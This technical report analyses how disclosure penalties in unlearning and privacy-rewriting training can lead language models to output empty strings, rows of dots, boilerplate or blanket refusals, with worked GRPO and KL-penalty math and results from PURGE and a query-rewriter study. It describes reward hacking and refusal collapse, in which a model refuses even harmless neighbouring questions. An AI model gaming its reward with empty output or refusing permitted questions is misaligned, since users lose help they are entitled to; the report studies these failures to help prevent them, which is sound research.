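# Language collapse under disclosure penalties: how training a model not to reveal information can teach it to output nothing or nonsense

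## What a disclosure penalty is and what collapse looks like

A disclosure penalty lowers a language model's score during training whenever its output reveals content the developers want to withhold, such as facts about a private person or instructions for making a weapon. Language collapse is one way such training can fail. Instead of coherent, informative text, the model comes to output nothing, repeated symbols or gibberish. This can happen because an empty or meaningless answer reveals nothing, so the penalty never applies to it.

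Most of the research comes from unlearning, which means training a finished model to stop showing specified knowledge without retraining it from scratch. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists personal data, copyrighted books and illegal content as typical targets. Researchers usually use forget prompts, which touch on the unwanted content, and retain prompts, on which the model should behave as it did before.

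### What developers use the penalty for

Forgetting a famous person is the best-studied case, mainly because a public benchmark, RWKU, supplies questions about well-known people. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) built a simple penalty for it. They asked the model questions about each person, had GPT-4 extract names and phrases that describe the person, guided by the model's answers, and kept the fifty most descriptive. During training, an output scores 1 if it contains none of these phrases and 0 if it contains any. The follow-up paper *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) points out that this all-or-nothing score doesn't measure how close a failing answer came to passing. Unlearning books works much the same way. Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on MUSE, a benchmark that requires a model to unlearn news articles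 or a book series.

Developers can aim a similar penalty at dangerous knowledge. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) lists unsafe material among the things an organisation may discover in a model after training and need to suppress. The WMDP benchmark tests for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers often want a model to flatly refuse questions about such topics, but it is much less clear that they want it to refuse a question about a film star.

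Some disclosure penalties apply to text that leaves the user's device. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) trained a small on-device model to rewrite each request before a large remote model receives it. The rewrite should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a script that renames files. The reward is −1 if the rewrite contains any sensitive detail that the task does not need. Otherwise, it rises with the share of needed details that the rewrite keeps, with a discount for excessive length. An empty rewrite would pass the leak test, so Huang and colleagues added a rule that gives it −1 as well.

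### Six answers to one question

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Bruce Lee, and a user asks which martial art Lee created. The forbidden phrases are his name, the style's name (Jeet Kune Do) and the titles of his films. Here are six outputs the model might produce, each scored 1 or 0 on three qualities.

| Output | No leak | Readable | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking answer: "Bruce Lee created Jeet Kune Do." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
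| Answer on the broader topic: "Many modern fighting styles combine strikes from boxing with kicks and holds from older Asian systems." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that question." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy boilerplate: "As an AI, I follow guidelines on responsible content and aim to respect ethical boundaries." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty string: (no text) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row of punctuation: ". . . . . . . . . ." | 1 | 0 | 0 |

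If training scores outputs only on the "No leak" column, every output except the leaking answer gets full marks, so the useful paragraph about fighting styles scores the same as the row of dots. A better leak detector would not change this. A careful human judge would catch paraphrases that word matching misses, such as an answer that translated the style's name into English, but would still find no leak in the dots.

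The readability column separates the empty string and the dots from the other outputs, although someone has to decide what a fluency measure should return for an empty string, since it has no sentences to judge. Readability doesn't flag the boilerplate, which is fluent English. Only the usefulness column singles out the answer on the broader topic.

Researchers also disagree about how useful a refusal is. Zhang and colleagues give a refusal full marks for helpfulness on a forget prompt because it deals with the user's request without leaking. Balbastre and colleagues want the model to give a broader answer where it can do so without a leak, and they treat blanket refusal as a failure to learn the intended behaviour. The table follows their standard in giving the refusal a 0. That seems right for Bruce Lee, since a reader can learn something about martial arts without learning anything about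 him. For a question about nerve agents, a refusal would deserve full marks because the broader answer may be worth little and carry some risk.

Real models have produced outputs like these. Balbastre and colleagues print an answer from a model they trained to forget Bruce Lee. It discusses taekwondo and martial arts in Hollywood, gets some details wrong and breaks off mid-sentence. Another of their models, asked about Karl Marx, produced two paragraphs on its guidelines and ethical boundaries. Zhang and colleagues asked several unlearned models where Stephen King's family settled when he was eleven. One replied that it was not familiar with King, another repeated the words "11 years old?" over and over, and a third produced only the German word "Antwort", which means "answer".

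### How a model comes to write nothing

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. After "Bruce Lee created", an ordinary model puts most of the probability on the first token of "Jeet Kune Do".

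The vocabulary also contains a special token that marks the end of the text. When the software picks it, the answer is complete. The software can pick it at the first step, so an empty answer is always possible and takes only one token to produce.

An empty answer can even be a model's single most likely output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, searched for the most probable answer to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, which had no training in following instructions, that answer was the empty string 70.7% of the time. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions with such training, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. These percentages don't measure how often the models said nothing. Good answers to an open question can be worded in an enormous number of ways, so each wording has a minute probability, but there is only one empty string. It can therefore be more probable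 than any individual good answer and still hardly ever appear when the software samples at random. The result does show that an empty answer has some probability before any disclosure penalty is applied.

### How training shifts the odds

Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The policy produces some outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert explains in *Training Overview* that a language model's reward normally applies to the whole answer, not to each word. If an empty answer avoids the penalty, its score is therefore credited entirely to the choice to end the text immediately.

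Much of the recent work on disclosure penalties uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train models on mathematics. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt, then takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable, with a cap on the effect of any one update.

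If the six outputs about Bruce Lee form one such group and the reward is the "No leak" column, the average reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The leaking answer gets a value of about −2.24, so the update strongly lowers its probability. Each of the others gets about +0.45, including the row of dots. If all six had leaked, or none had, every value would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. GRPO also cannot reinforce an output that the policy never samples, so which of the five harmless outputs a training run ends up with depends heavily on which ones the policy samples.

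Many training runs add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for an output *y* to a prompt *x* averages the quantity

log π(*y* | *x*) − log π_ref(*y* | *x*)

over outputs sampled from the policy π, where π_ref is the reference model. If the reference model would write a row of dots once in a million tries and the policy now writes it half the time, each such output adds about 13 to the average (in natural logarithms). An output that the reference model would often have written anyway adds little. The developer multiplies the result by a coefficient and subtracts it from the reward. So the KL penalty does distinguish between the dots and a polite refusal, provided the coefficient is large enough for the difference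 to count.

Lambert, in *Regularization*, describes this as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples of developers who leave it out. Lambert also lists nonsensical or repeated text, sudden switches of language, and too many special characters as possible results of over-optimising a reward. These symptoms can appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback even without a disclosure penalty.

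A disclosure penalty can also work without sampling any outputs. Ordinary training raises the probability of each next token in a text. Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method, does the reverse and directly lowers the probability of the forbidden text. The probability taken from "Jeet Kune Do" moves to other tokens, and the penalty doesn't specify which ones. The "Antwort" answer came from a model trained with gradient ascent. The repeated "11 years old?" came from negative preference optimization, a related but gentler method that also learns only from examples of unwanted text.

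Literal gibberish is well documented for methods that directly lower the probability of forbidden text. Under reinforcement learning, the well-documented outcomes are refusals, boilerplate and very short or near-empty answers, so "Antwort" is not proof of what GRPO does.

### Which collapse is which

The word "collapse" covers several failures in this literature. Language collapse, as defined above, is a failure of the text itself, with the empty string and the row of dots as its extremes. Researchers often call such outputs degenerate, meaning that they score well on the penalty only because they contain nothing useful. Empty filler such as the policy boilerplate is also degenerate, even though it is grammatical. Balbastre and colleagues use the word more broadly. Their scoring rubric counts refusals and apologies as "degenerate avoidance", along with repetition and incoherence.

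In refusal collapse, the model still writes fluently but refuses or dodges nearly every prompt near the forbidden subject. A question about the history of kung fu gets the same apology as a question about Bruce Lee. Balbastre and colleagues use the term this way, and their audit counts generic talk about AI policy as a form of refusal. The practical reason to distinguish the two failures is that a reward for fluent writing would not prevent refusal collapse, since an apology is as fluent as anything else the model writes.

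Mode collapse is a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a policy that settles on a narrow range of outputs, each of which still scores well. For example, a model might answer every question about martial arts with the same excellent paragraph on taekwondo. This fault only shows across many answers, whereas a single row of dots is enough to suggest language collapse. The two can coincide, as when a policy always returns an empty string.

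"Model collapse" usually refers to a different problem, the decline in quality when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. The training data causes that decline, which can happen without a penalty. But Zaradoukas and colleagues use "model collapse" for the loss of fluency that follows when gradient ascent goes too far, which this report calls language collapse.

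## Theory: why saying nothing maximises the reward

Zaradoukas and colleagues call their forgetting method PURGE (Policy Unlearning through Relative Group Erasure). Its disclosure penalty, the all-or-nothing score for forbidden phrases, is a good test case because it is about as simple as one can be. When an entry on the forbidden list has several words, an output must contain all of them to score 0. If the list includes "rich man", an answer containing only "man" still scores 1.

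An empty output scores 1, and no output can score higher. A policy's average reward is 1 minus the share of its outputs that leak. A policy that always returns the empty string therefore gets the same perfect average as one that always apologises or one that writes a different informative paragraph each time without ever naming the person.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes this point more generally. When a reward can only be 0 or 1, every policy that produces only valid outputs has the same expected reward, so the objective is flat across them. The paper covers reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where this flatness reduces variety because a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that finds many. With a disclosure penalty, it can do much more harm because worthless outputs can score as well as useful ones.

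Before GRPO existed, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) described a related problem in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They pointed out that maximising reward alone gives a language model no reason to keep its range of outputs. If one sequence has the highest reward, the best policy produces that sequence every time. They called this distribution collapse and cited earlier work in translation, summarisation, story writing and dialogue in which text had degenerated. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, as a huge number do under a disclosure penalty, the best policies put all their probability on those sequences and can divide it among them in any way.

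### Short answers leak less

All clean outputs score the same, but some kinds of answer are more likely to be clean. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of causing a leak, whatever came before it. An answer of *n* tokens is then clean with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 tokens, 0.82 for 20 and 1 for an empty answer.

The average reward therefore rises as answers get shorter, even though the reward does not measure length. If a policy writes 100-token and 20-token answers equally often, about 69% of its clean answers are short, so training that reinforces clean answers will mostly reinforce short ones.

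Assuming that every token carries the same independent risk of a leak is crude, because leaks cluster where the question calls for the forbidden information. A model asked who wrote *The Shining* will probably leak in the first few tokens or not at all, so cutting the answer from 100 tokens to 20 does little to reduce the risk. The argument works better for open-ended requests, such as writing a biography, where every sentence could mention a title. The assumption also ignores differences between kinds of text. A stock apology is very unlikely to contain a forbidden phrase unless it repeats the person's name.

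### What a KL penalty does to the tie

A KL penalty breaks the tie by charging the policy for moving away from the reference model. With a coefficient β, training tries to maximise

*J*(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The best possible policy has a simple formula. Define a distribution *G* by

*G*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β[log *G*(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*) + log *Z*]. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

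*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ *G*).

The first term does not depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals *G*, so *G* is the unique optimum. Under *G*, the probability of each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that on some forget prompt the reference model leaks 95% of the time, gives a useful clean answer 3% of the time, refuses 1.8% and produces degenerate output 0.2%. The optimum for several values of β is then as follows.

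| | Leak | Useful | Refusal | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 95% | 3% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| β = 1 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| β = 0.3 | 40.4% | 35.8% | 21.5% | 2.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.09% | 59.9% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Useful answers outnumber degenerate ones by 15 to 1 in every row. The three clean kinds have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their relative odds don't change. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any two outputs with equal rewards and any β above zero. It also shows that the result holds if the developer computes the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy.

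The last row is what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference model with its invalid outputs removed. Korbak and colleagues had described the same idea using the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Their ideal policy gives cursing outputs zero probability and keeps all other outputs in their original proportions, "hence no degeneration".

Filtering increases the degenerate share from 0.2% to 4%, because it redistributes the 95% of probability that was on leaking outputs to the clean ones. But no clean output can become more than 20 times as likely, which is 1 divided by the reference model's clean rate. If the reference model rarely writes an empty answer, the filtered model will rarely write one either. Filtering does still favour short answers, because it discards long ones more often.

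So the simple argument for collapse is incomplete. It shows correctly that an empty answer gets full marks, but with a fixed reference model and perfect optimisation, full marks don't make gibberish any more likely relative to a useful clean answer. Something else has to tip the balance. (Gradient ascent is a different case, because its loss can keep falling without limit and has no such optimum to settle at.)

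### Weak penalties and imperfect models

The most obvious candidate is a very weak or absent KL penalty. At β = 0 the formula no longer applies, all clean policies tie again, and the outcome depends on the path training takes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) cites earlier evidence that models exploit automatically checked constraints on their outputs when the KL penalty is weak.

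A weak KL penalty can also cause trouble because real models cannot reach the ideal optimum. For instance, a network may be unable to write useful answers on a subject without occasionally revealing what it should withhold. Dymetman uses the objective to compare any two policies. The difference in their scores is the difference in their clean rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences. As β shrinks, any advantage in clean rate eventually outweighs the difference in KL divergence.

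We can work through this with the same reference model. Suppose the network can learn only one of three behaviours: useful answers that leak 3% of the time, refusals that leak 1% of the time by repeating the person's name, or degenerate outputs that never leak. The leak rates are invented, but the scores are calculated from the formula.

| Habit | Clean rate | KL divergence | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.02 | Score at β = 0.001 |
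|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answers | 0.97 | 3.27 | **0.807** | 0.905 | 0.967 |
| Refusals | 0.99 | 3.92 | 0.794 | **0.912** | 0.986 |
| Degenerate outputs | 1.00 | 6.21 | 0.689 | 0.876 | **0.994** |

Useful answers score highest when β is above about 0.03, refusals score highest between about 0.004 and 0.03, and degenerate outputs score highest below that. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001, which falls in the degenerate range, as a commonly used value. The ranking depends entirely on the leftover leaks. If the network could write useful answers that never leaked, they would score highest at every β above zero. The danger therefore comes from combining a small β with useful answers that are hard to keep free of leaks.

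Dymetman demonstrates the mechanism on a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. However, the model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. At β = 0.5 the trained model gives 37% of its probability to the sequence 0, 0, 0. At β = 0.2 it gives 97% to the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it gives 97% to 0, 0, 0 alone. Training favours the repeated sequences because the model can produce them by copying the previous token at each step, which makes the first and last tokens match. The same model could have stayed much closer to the filtered model if training had aimed at that directly.

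The repeated symbol in the toy model is limited evidence about large language models, where each step can depend on everything written so far. Dymetman presents the link from small β to collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Still, the outcome depends on which valid outputs are easiest to produce reliably. An empty answer is easier because it takes only one correct decision, while a long clean answer has to avoid the forbidden phrases at every step.

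Letting the toy model see both earlier tokens did not fully prevent collapse. At small β, steep early gains in validity still pushed it towards a single sequence before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, which suggests that a developer who needs a small β may do better to lower it in stages.

The effect of a given β also depends on the target. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of outputs valid requires a β of about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's outputs are valid, and about 0.45 if half are. A developer who uses the same β for every person the model should forget is therefore training for different amounts of forgetting.

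### Why equal rewards can still drift apart

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a task with two right answers. Producing either "1" or "2" in the correct format earned a reward of 1.0, and anything else earned 0. In ordinary training with a KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, and most settled on "1", which the original model already preferred. Perfect optimisation would have kept some of each answer, unless the original model almost never wrote "2".

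Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyse an idealised learner that chooses among separate outcomes. If outcomes *i* and *j* have probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ and advantages *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ (how far each reward exceeds the average), then the logarithm of *p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

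Outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, but the learner samples the more likely outcome more often and therefore reinforces it more often. Its probability grows faster as a result, which makes the learner sample it even more.

Whether this drift favours degenerate outputs depends on what counts as an outcome. If all useful answers count as one outcome, they start at 3%, against 0.2% for degenerate outputs, and the drift favours them. But suppose the 3% is spread evenly over 10,000 different wordings, while the 0.2% all belongs to the empty string. The empty string is then more than 600 times as probable as any individual useful answer, and the drift favours it. This could plausibly arise in practice, because Yoshida and colleagues found that the empty string is often a model's single most probable output.

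Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. An update that reinforces one paragraph on martial arts also makes similar paragraphs more likely, so the probabilities of useful answers partly rise together. Refusals have an advantage in both cases, because models tend to write them in a few stock phrases that each have a fairly high probability.

Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable with or without a KL penalty. Their equation describes only the effect of the reward, and a KL penalty pushes against that effect, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The drift also slows as leaks become rare, because the advantage of a clean answer shrinks towards zero.

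### A reference that moves

At the start of each round of its outer loop, PURGE sets the reference model to the current policy. If it runs only one round, the reference remains the original model, but with more rounds, the KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since the latest round began.

Under perfect optimisation, this would weaken the penalty without changing the odds of useful versus degenerate outputs. Each round multiplies the probability of clean outputs relative to leaks by the same factor, so ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same distribution as one round at β = 0.1. In the example above, leaks would fall from 95% to 0.09%, and useful answers would still outnumber degenerate ones by 15 to 1.

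Imperfect optimisation can change the odds between useful and degenerate outputs. Suppose that noise or biased updates double the odds of degenerate outputs relative to useful ones in each round. A fixed reference would keep pulling the odds back towards the original 15 to 1 in favour of useful outputs. A refreshed reference would include the doubling, so the next round would start from the shifted odds. After ten such rounds, the odds would be about 68 to 1 in favour of degenerate outputs. Mroueh shows that with a fixed reference, the exact GRPO solution preserves the original odds among rewarded outputs in every round.

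### What GRPO can and cannot reinforce

GRPO only learns from outputs that the policy happens to sample. When a fraction *p* of the outputs for a prompt are clean and the rest leak, Mroueh's formulas for the two advantages are

clean: +√((1 − *p*)/*p*)  leaking: −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

If one output in a group of eight is clean, then *p* = 1/8. The clean output gets √7, or about +2.65, and each of the seven leaking outputs gets about −0.38. A rare clean output therefore has a large effect on the update. If that output is a row of dots, it gets the same +2.65 that a useful paragraph would have.

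When all eight outputs are clean, they tie and every advantage is zero, even if four are rows of dots and four are good answers. GRPO can therefore stay at whatever mixture of clean outputs it reached first. Ties among leaking outputs matter early in training, because a model that leaks 95% of the time will produce an all-leaking group about 66% of the time.

The normalisation also weakens a KL penalty relative to the reward. The raw rewards for clean and leaking outputs differ by 1, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gap is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is at least 2, and at *p* = 1/8 it is about 3, so the same β has about a third of the restraining effect it would have with the raw reward.

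In practice, the most important of these problems seems to be that useful clean answers may be too rare to sample. The example assumed a rate of 3%, which was optimistic. A model that has always answered questions about Bruce Lee by talking about Bruce Lee might give a useful answer without any forbidden phrase once in 100,000 tries. If refusals stay at 1.8% and degenerate outputs at 0.2%, the filtered model would produce about 90% refusals, 10% degenerate outputs and 0.05% useful answers. This can happen even if optimisation works correctly, because the KL penalty preserves the original odds among clean outputs, and useful answers were already rare among them.

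In theory, a small bonus for usefulness could correct this. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, two outputs end up equally probable when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. At β = 0.01, a bonus of about 0.075 would make useful answers as common as refusals, even though they start out 1,800 times rarer. But GRPO can't reward an answer it never samples. This is one reason to use a warm start, a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning that makes useful answers more likely.

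This also helps to explain why refusals are so prominent in the evidence on reinforcement learning. Developers train chat models to apologise, so an apology that reveals nothing is already fairly likely when reinforcement learning starts, while a string of symbols is usually unlikely.

### The weight of a single token

GRPO could also favour empty answers because it divides each output's contribution by the number of tokens in it, as the formula in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) shows. PURGE's objective does the same. If a clean answer of 100 tokens has an advantage of 2.65, each token gets a weight of 0.0265. An empty answer with the same advantage consists only of the end-of-text token, which gets the full 2.65.

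At the first position, then, the decision to stop gets a hundred times as much weight as the decision to start a good 100-token answer. Reinforcing the other 99 tokens also helps make similar answers more likely, but the model only reaches those tokens if it doesn't stop first.

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same basic weight. In a group with seven leaking answers of 100 tokens each and one empty answer, the empty answer's end-of-text token has a weighted advantage of about 0.33 under GRPO's rule and 0.004 under DAPO's, which is almost ninety times smaller.

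*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this length bias in GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that short rewarded outputs get more reinforcement per token, while long punished outputs get less punishment per token, which favours long leaks over short ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that these two effects generally balance within a GRPO step, so the overall effect is modest. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method, where rewarded outputs come to dominate the updates and answers get steadily shorter.

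None of this work concerns disclosure penalties. Length normalisation could plausibly speed up a collapse once the policy has begun to sample empty answers, but it probably wouldn't cause one alone, because an output the policy never samples gets no weight under either rule.

### What PURGE's guarantees promise

Zaradoukas and colleagues prove two main results about their method. The first is that each update multiplies the probability of forbidden text by at most 1 − ηε, where η is the step size and ε is the clip threshold, which limits the effect of one update. After *T* updates, the leak rate is at most (1 − ηε)ᵀ times its starting value, so it falls geometrically towards zero.

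Geometric decay can be very slow. With a common clip threshold of 0.2 and a step size of 0.000005, the largest learning rate the paper lists for its comparison methods, the bound takes nearly 700,000 updates to halve. The proof also assumes that every update lowers the probability of every leaking answer. GRPO doesn't ensure this, since a group of eight leaking answers produces no reward signal.

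A second version of the theorem allows for some continuing influence from the original model, which Zaradoukas and colleagues use to explain why some leakage persisted in their experiments. In that version, the leak rate settles at or below the original model's. This is a weak guarantee, because a model that had forgotten nothing would satisfy it. Neither version constrains what replaces the forbidden text, so a policy that moved all of its probability to the empty string would satisfy both.

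The other main result limits the damage to usefulness. For any measure of utility between 0 and 1, the change in its average is at most

√(KL/2),

where KL is the divergence of the trained model from the original. The proof combines two standard facts: the average of such a measure can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two models (the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event), and Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by √(KL/2). Zaradoukas and colleagues report a KL divergence of about 0.05, so utility should fall by at most 0.158.

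If 0.05 is the divergence for whole answers to the prompts in question, it rules out collapse, because a share of degenerate answers that started at 0.2% could not exceed about 3%. But the inequality applies to any measure between 0 and 1, including the forgetting reward, so a KL divergence of 0.05 would also prevent the leak rate from falling by more than about 16 percentage points.

Thorough forgetting requires a much larger KL divergence. By Dymetman's formula, a model that leaks 95% of the time must reach a KL divergence of at least log 20, or about 3.0, to stop leaking completely. The limit on utility loss is then 1.22, but the utility measure can't change by more than 1 anyway. So the guarantee is only informative when the model's behaviour on those prompts has changed fairly little.

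Two further gaps limit how much the 0.05 can reassure a developer. The theorem is about retain prompts, but PURGE's training applies the KL penalty on questions about the person to forget, and a small divergence on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee a small divergence on another. PURGE also estimates the divergence token by token. If 0.05 is an average per token, the divergence for a 20-token answer is about 1.0 and the limit on utility loss is 0.71. At 40 tokens the limit reaches 1, so it no longer excludes any loss of utility.

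### What PURGE did in practice

The main experiments used Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and the famous people in the RWKU benchmark. The main result was 11% unlearning effectiveness with 98% of the original utility preserved. The table compares some of the underlying scores with those for negative preference optimization (NPO). Higher scores are better on every measure except the forget questions, where a lower score means the model reproduces less of the correct answer.

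| Measure | Original model | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: fill in the blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 |
| Forget: direct questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
| Forget: adversarial questions | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |
| Neighbouring facts: direct questions | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.457 |
| General ability | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.683 |
| Fluency | 133.58 | 140.90 | 133.15 |

This experiment shows no sign of language collapse, even though the reward would have given an empty string full marks. That fits the theory for a policy that stays close to its reference. But the experiment is a weak test of what happens under stronger pressure, because PURGE left most of the knowledge in place. On TOFU, another unlearning benchmark, PURGE raised a smaller model's forget quality from about 10⁻²² to 10⁻¹⁹, where 1 is perfect, while its utility barely changed, from 0.5992 to 0.5990.

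A model can preserve utility without staying close to the original. NPO removed far more information about the target people, and the resulting model scored slightly higher than the original on general ability, though it lost more of the neighbouring facts. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute NPO's advantage partly to a much larger set of forget data.

The 5.48% rise in fluency shows only that the model still wrote varied text on ordinary requests. The score measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, so an empty answer to a question about Stephen King would not have affected it.

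The individual training runs provide a little evidence about larger movements away from the reference model. Most models stayed at a low KL divergence throughout, but a handful spiked to much higher values and performed worse than the others. We would expect this if moving far from the reference damages a model, but a correlation across a few runs can't establish which caused which.

The answers that Zaradoukas and colleagues print are fluent but false, rather than blank or garbled. Asked for the title of King's first published novel, the original model answered *Carrie* and the trained model answered Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. Asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", the trained model answered "Paper Rosie". The worked example left out this kind of clean output. A reference model is much more likely to name the wrong novel than to write nothing, so a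 policy that preserves the odds should produce more false answers than blanks. The binary reward treats all these outputs the same. If the forbidden list contains "Paper Roses", "Paper Rosie" and a row of dots both earn 1.

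## Controlled experiments: removing the reward for usefulness

If the theory is right, a disclosure penalty needs a second reward term to separate useful answers from worthless ones. The simplest test is to train a model with both terms, then again without the usefulness term. Huang and colleagues did this with their query rewriter, the small on-device model that strips unneeded personal details from a request before sending it to a large remote model.

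### How the rewriter earns its reward

The rewriter is Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and the remote model is GPT-4o. Each request comes with a list of essential spans, which are words and phrases the remote model needs for the task, and a list of non-essential spans, which are sensitive details it doesn't need. In the general part of the benchmark, an average request has about 98 words, four essential spans and five non-essential ones. The medical part consists of exam-style questions with irrelevant personal details added. It is harder because the sensitive facts often decide the answer.

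In one request, a user asks how to tell a partner about a father's schizophrenia and also mentions being between jobs and living off savings. The trained rewriter kept the references to the schizophrenia and the partner but dropped the details about work and savings.

The privacy term gives −1 to any rewrite that is empty or reveals a non-essential span. A span counts as revealed if all its content words appear in the rewrite, or if an automatic measure of similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold.

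The usefulness term is ρ^α, where ρ is recall, the fraction of essential spans that the rewrite keeps. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, which makes the curve concave, so each span kept adds less than the one before. With α = 0.5 and four essential spans, the first adds 0.5 and the last only 0.13, whereas with ρ alone each would add 0.25. Huang and colleagues wanted a strong signal early in training, when a rewrite may keep very little.

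A rewriter could also raise its recall by padding the text with anything that might match an essential span. To prevent this, the reward includes a brevity factor,

min(1, exp(1 − length/target)),

where the target is the length of a reference rewrite by a stronger model. A rewrite of twice the target length keeps only 37% of its usefulness score. Rewrites shorter than the target lose nothing, so this factor doesn't discourage very short text.

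The reward for a rewrite that passes the privacy test is the usefulness term multiplied by the brevity factor. The table applies this formula to some possible rewrites of the schizophrenia request, with α = 0.5 and two essential spans, the father's illness and the partner. The last column replaces the usefulness term with a constant 1, which is an assumption because Huang and colleagues don't give a formula for the reward without that term.

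| Rewrite | Full reward | No usefulness term |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I tell my partner about my father's schizophrenia?" | 1 | 1 |
| "How do I talk to my partner?" | 0.71 | 1 |
| "Any advice?" | 0 | 1 |
| A row of dots | 0 | 1 |
| The original request, copied | −1 | −1 |
| Empty string | −1 | −1 |

### What happened without each half

Huang and colleagues retrained the rewriter twice, once without the usefulness term and once without the privacy term. The leak rate below is the share of rewrites that reveal at least one non-essential span.

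| Training reward | Leak rate, general requests | Essential details kept, medical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.0% | 71.0% |
| No usefulness term | 3.3% | 29.9% |
| No privacy term | 49.7% | 83.0% |

Without the usefulness term, near-empty rewrites reportedly became optimal. On general requests, the share of essential details that the rewriter kept fell from 59.8% under the full reward to roughly half that, while the leak rate fell by only 4.7 percentage points. On medical requests there was even less room for improvement, since the full reward had already brought the leak rate down to 4.2%.

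The paper gives no lengths or examples of the "near-empty" rewrites. Medical requests have 3.8 essential spans on average, so keeping 29.9% of them means keeping about one per request. This fits a rewrite of a few words that still mentions a symptom or a diagnosis, but not a model that always writes dots.

The leak rates cover only the details on the benchmark's list, so they probably understate how much privacy very short rewrites gain. A three-word rewrite also has little room for other clues, such as harmless-looking details that could identify someone in combination. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to look for any kind of leak, including such clues, it flagged 68.4% of the rewrites from the model trained with the full reward.

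Huang and colleagues say that copying the input became dominant without the privacy term. This also slightly overstates their results, since a complete copy would keep every essential detail and leak on almost every request. The brevity factor, which lowers the reward for long copies, probably explains the difference. *PrivMeSA* (2026) reports a similar test on a medical system that consults a remote model. When the reward covered only accuracy, 40.1% of training episodes still sent a personal detail, down from 51% at the start of training. When the reward included privacy terms, 6.6% did.

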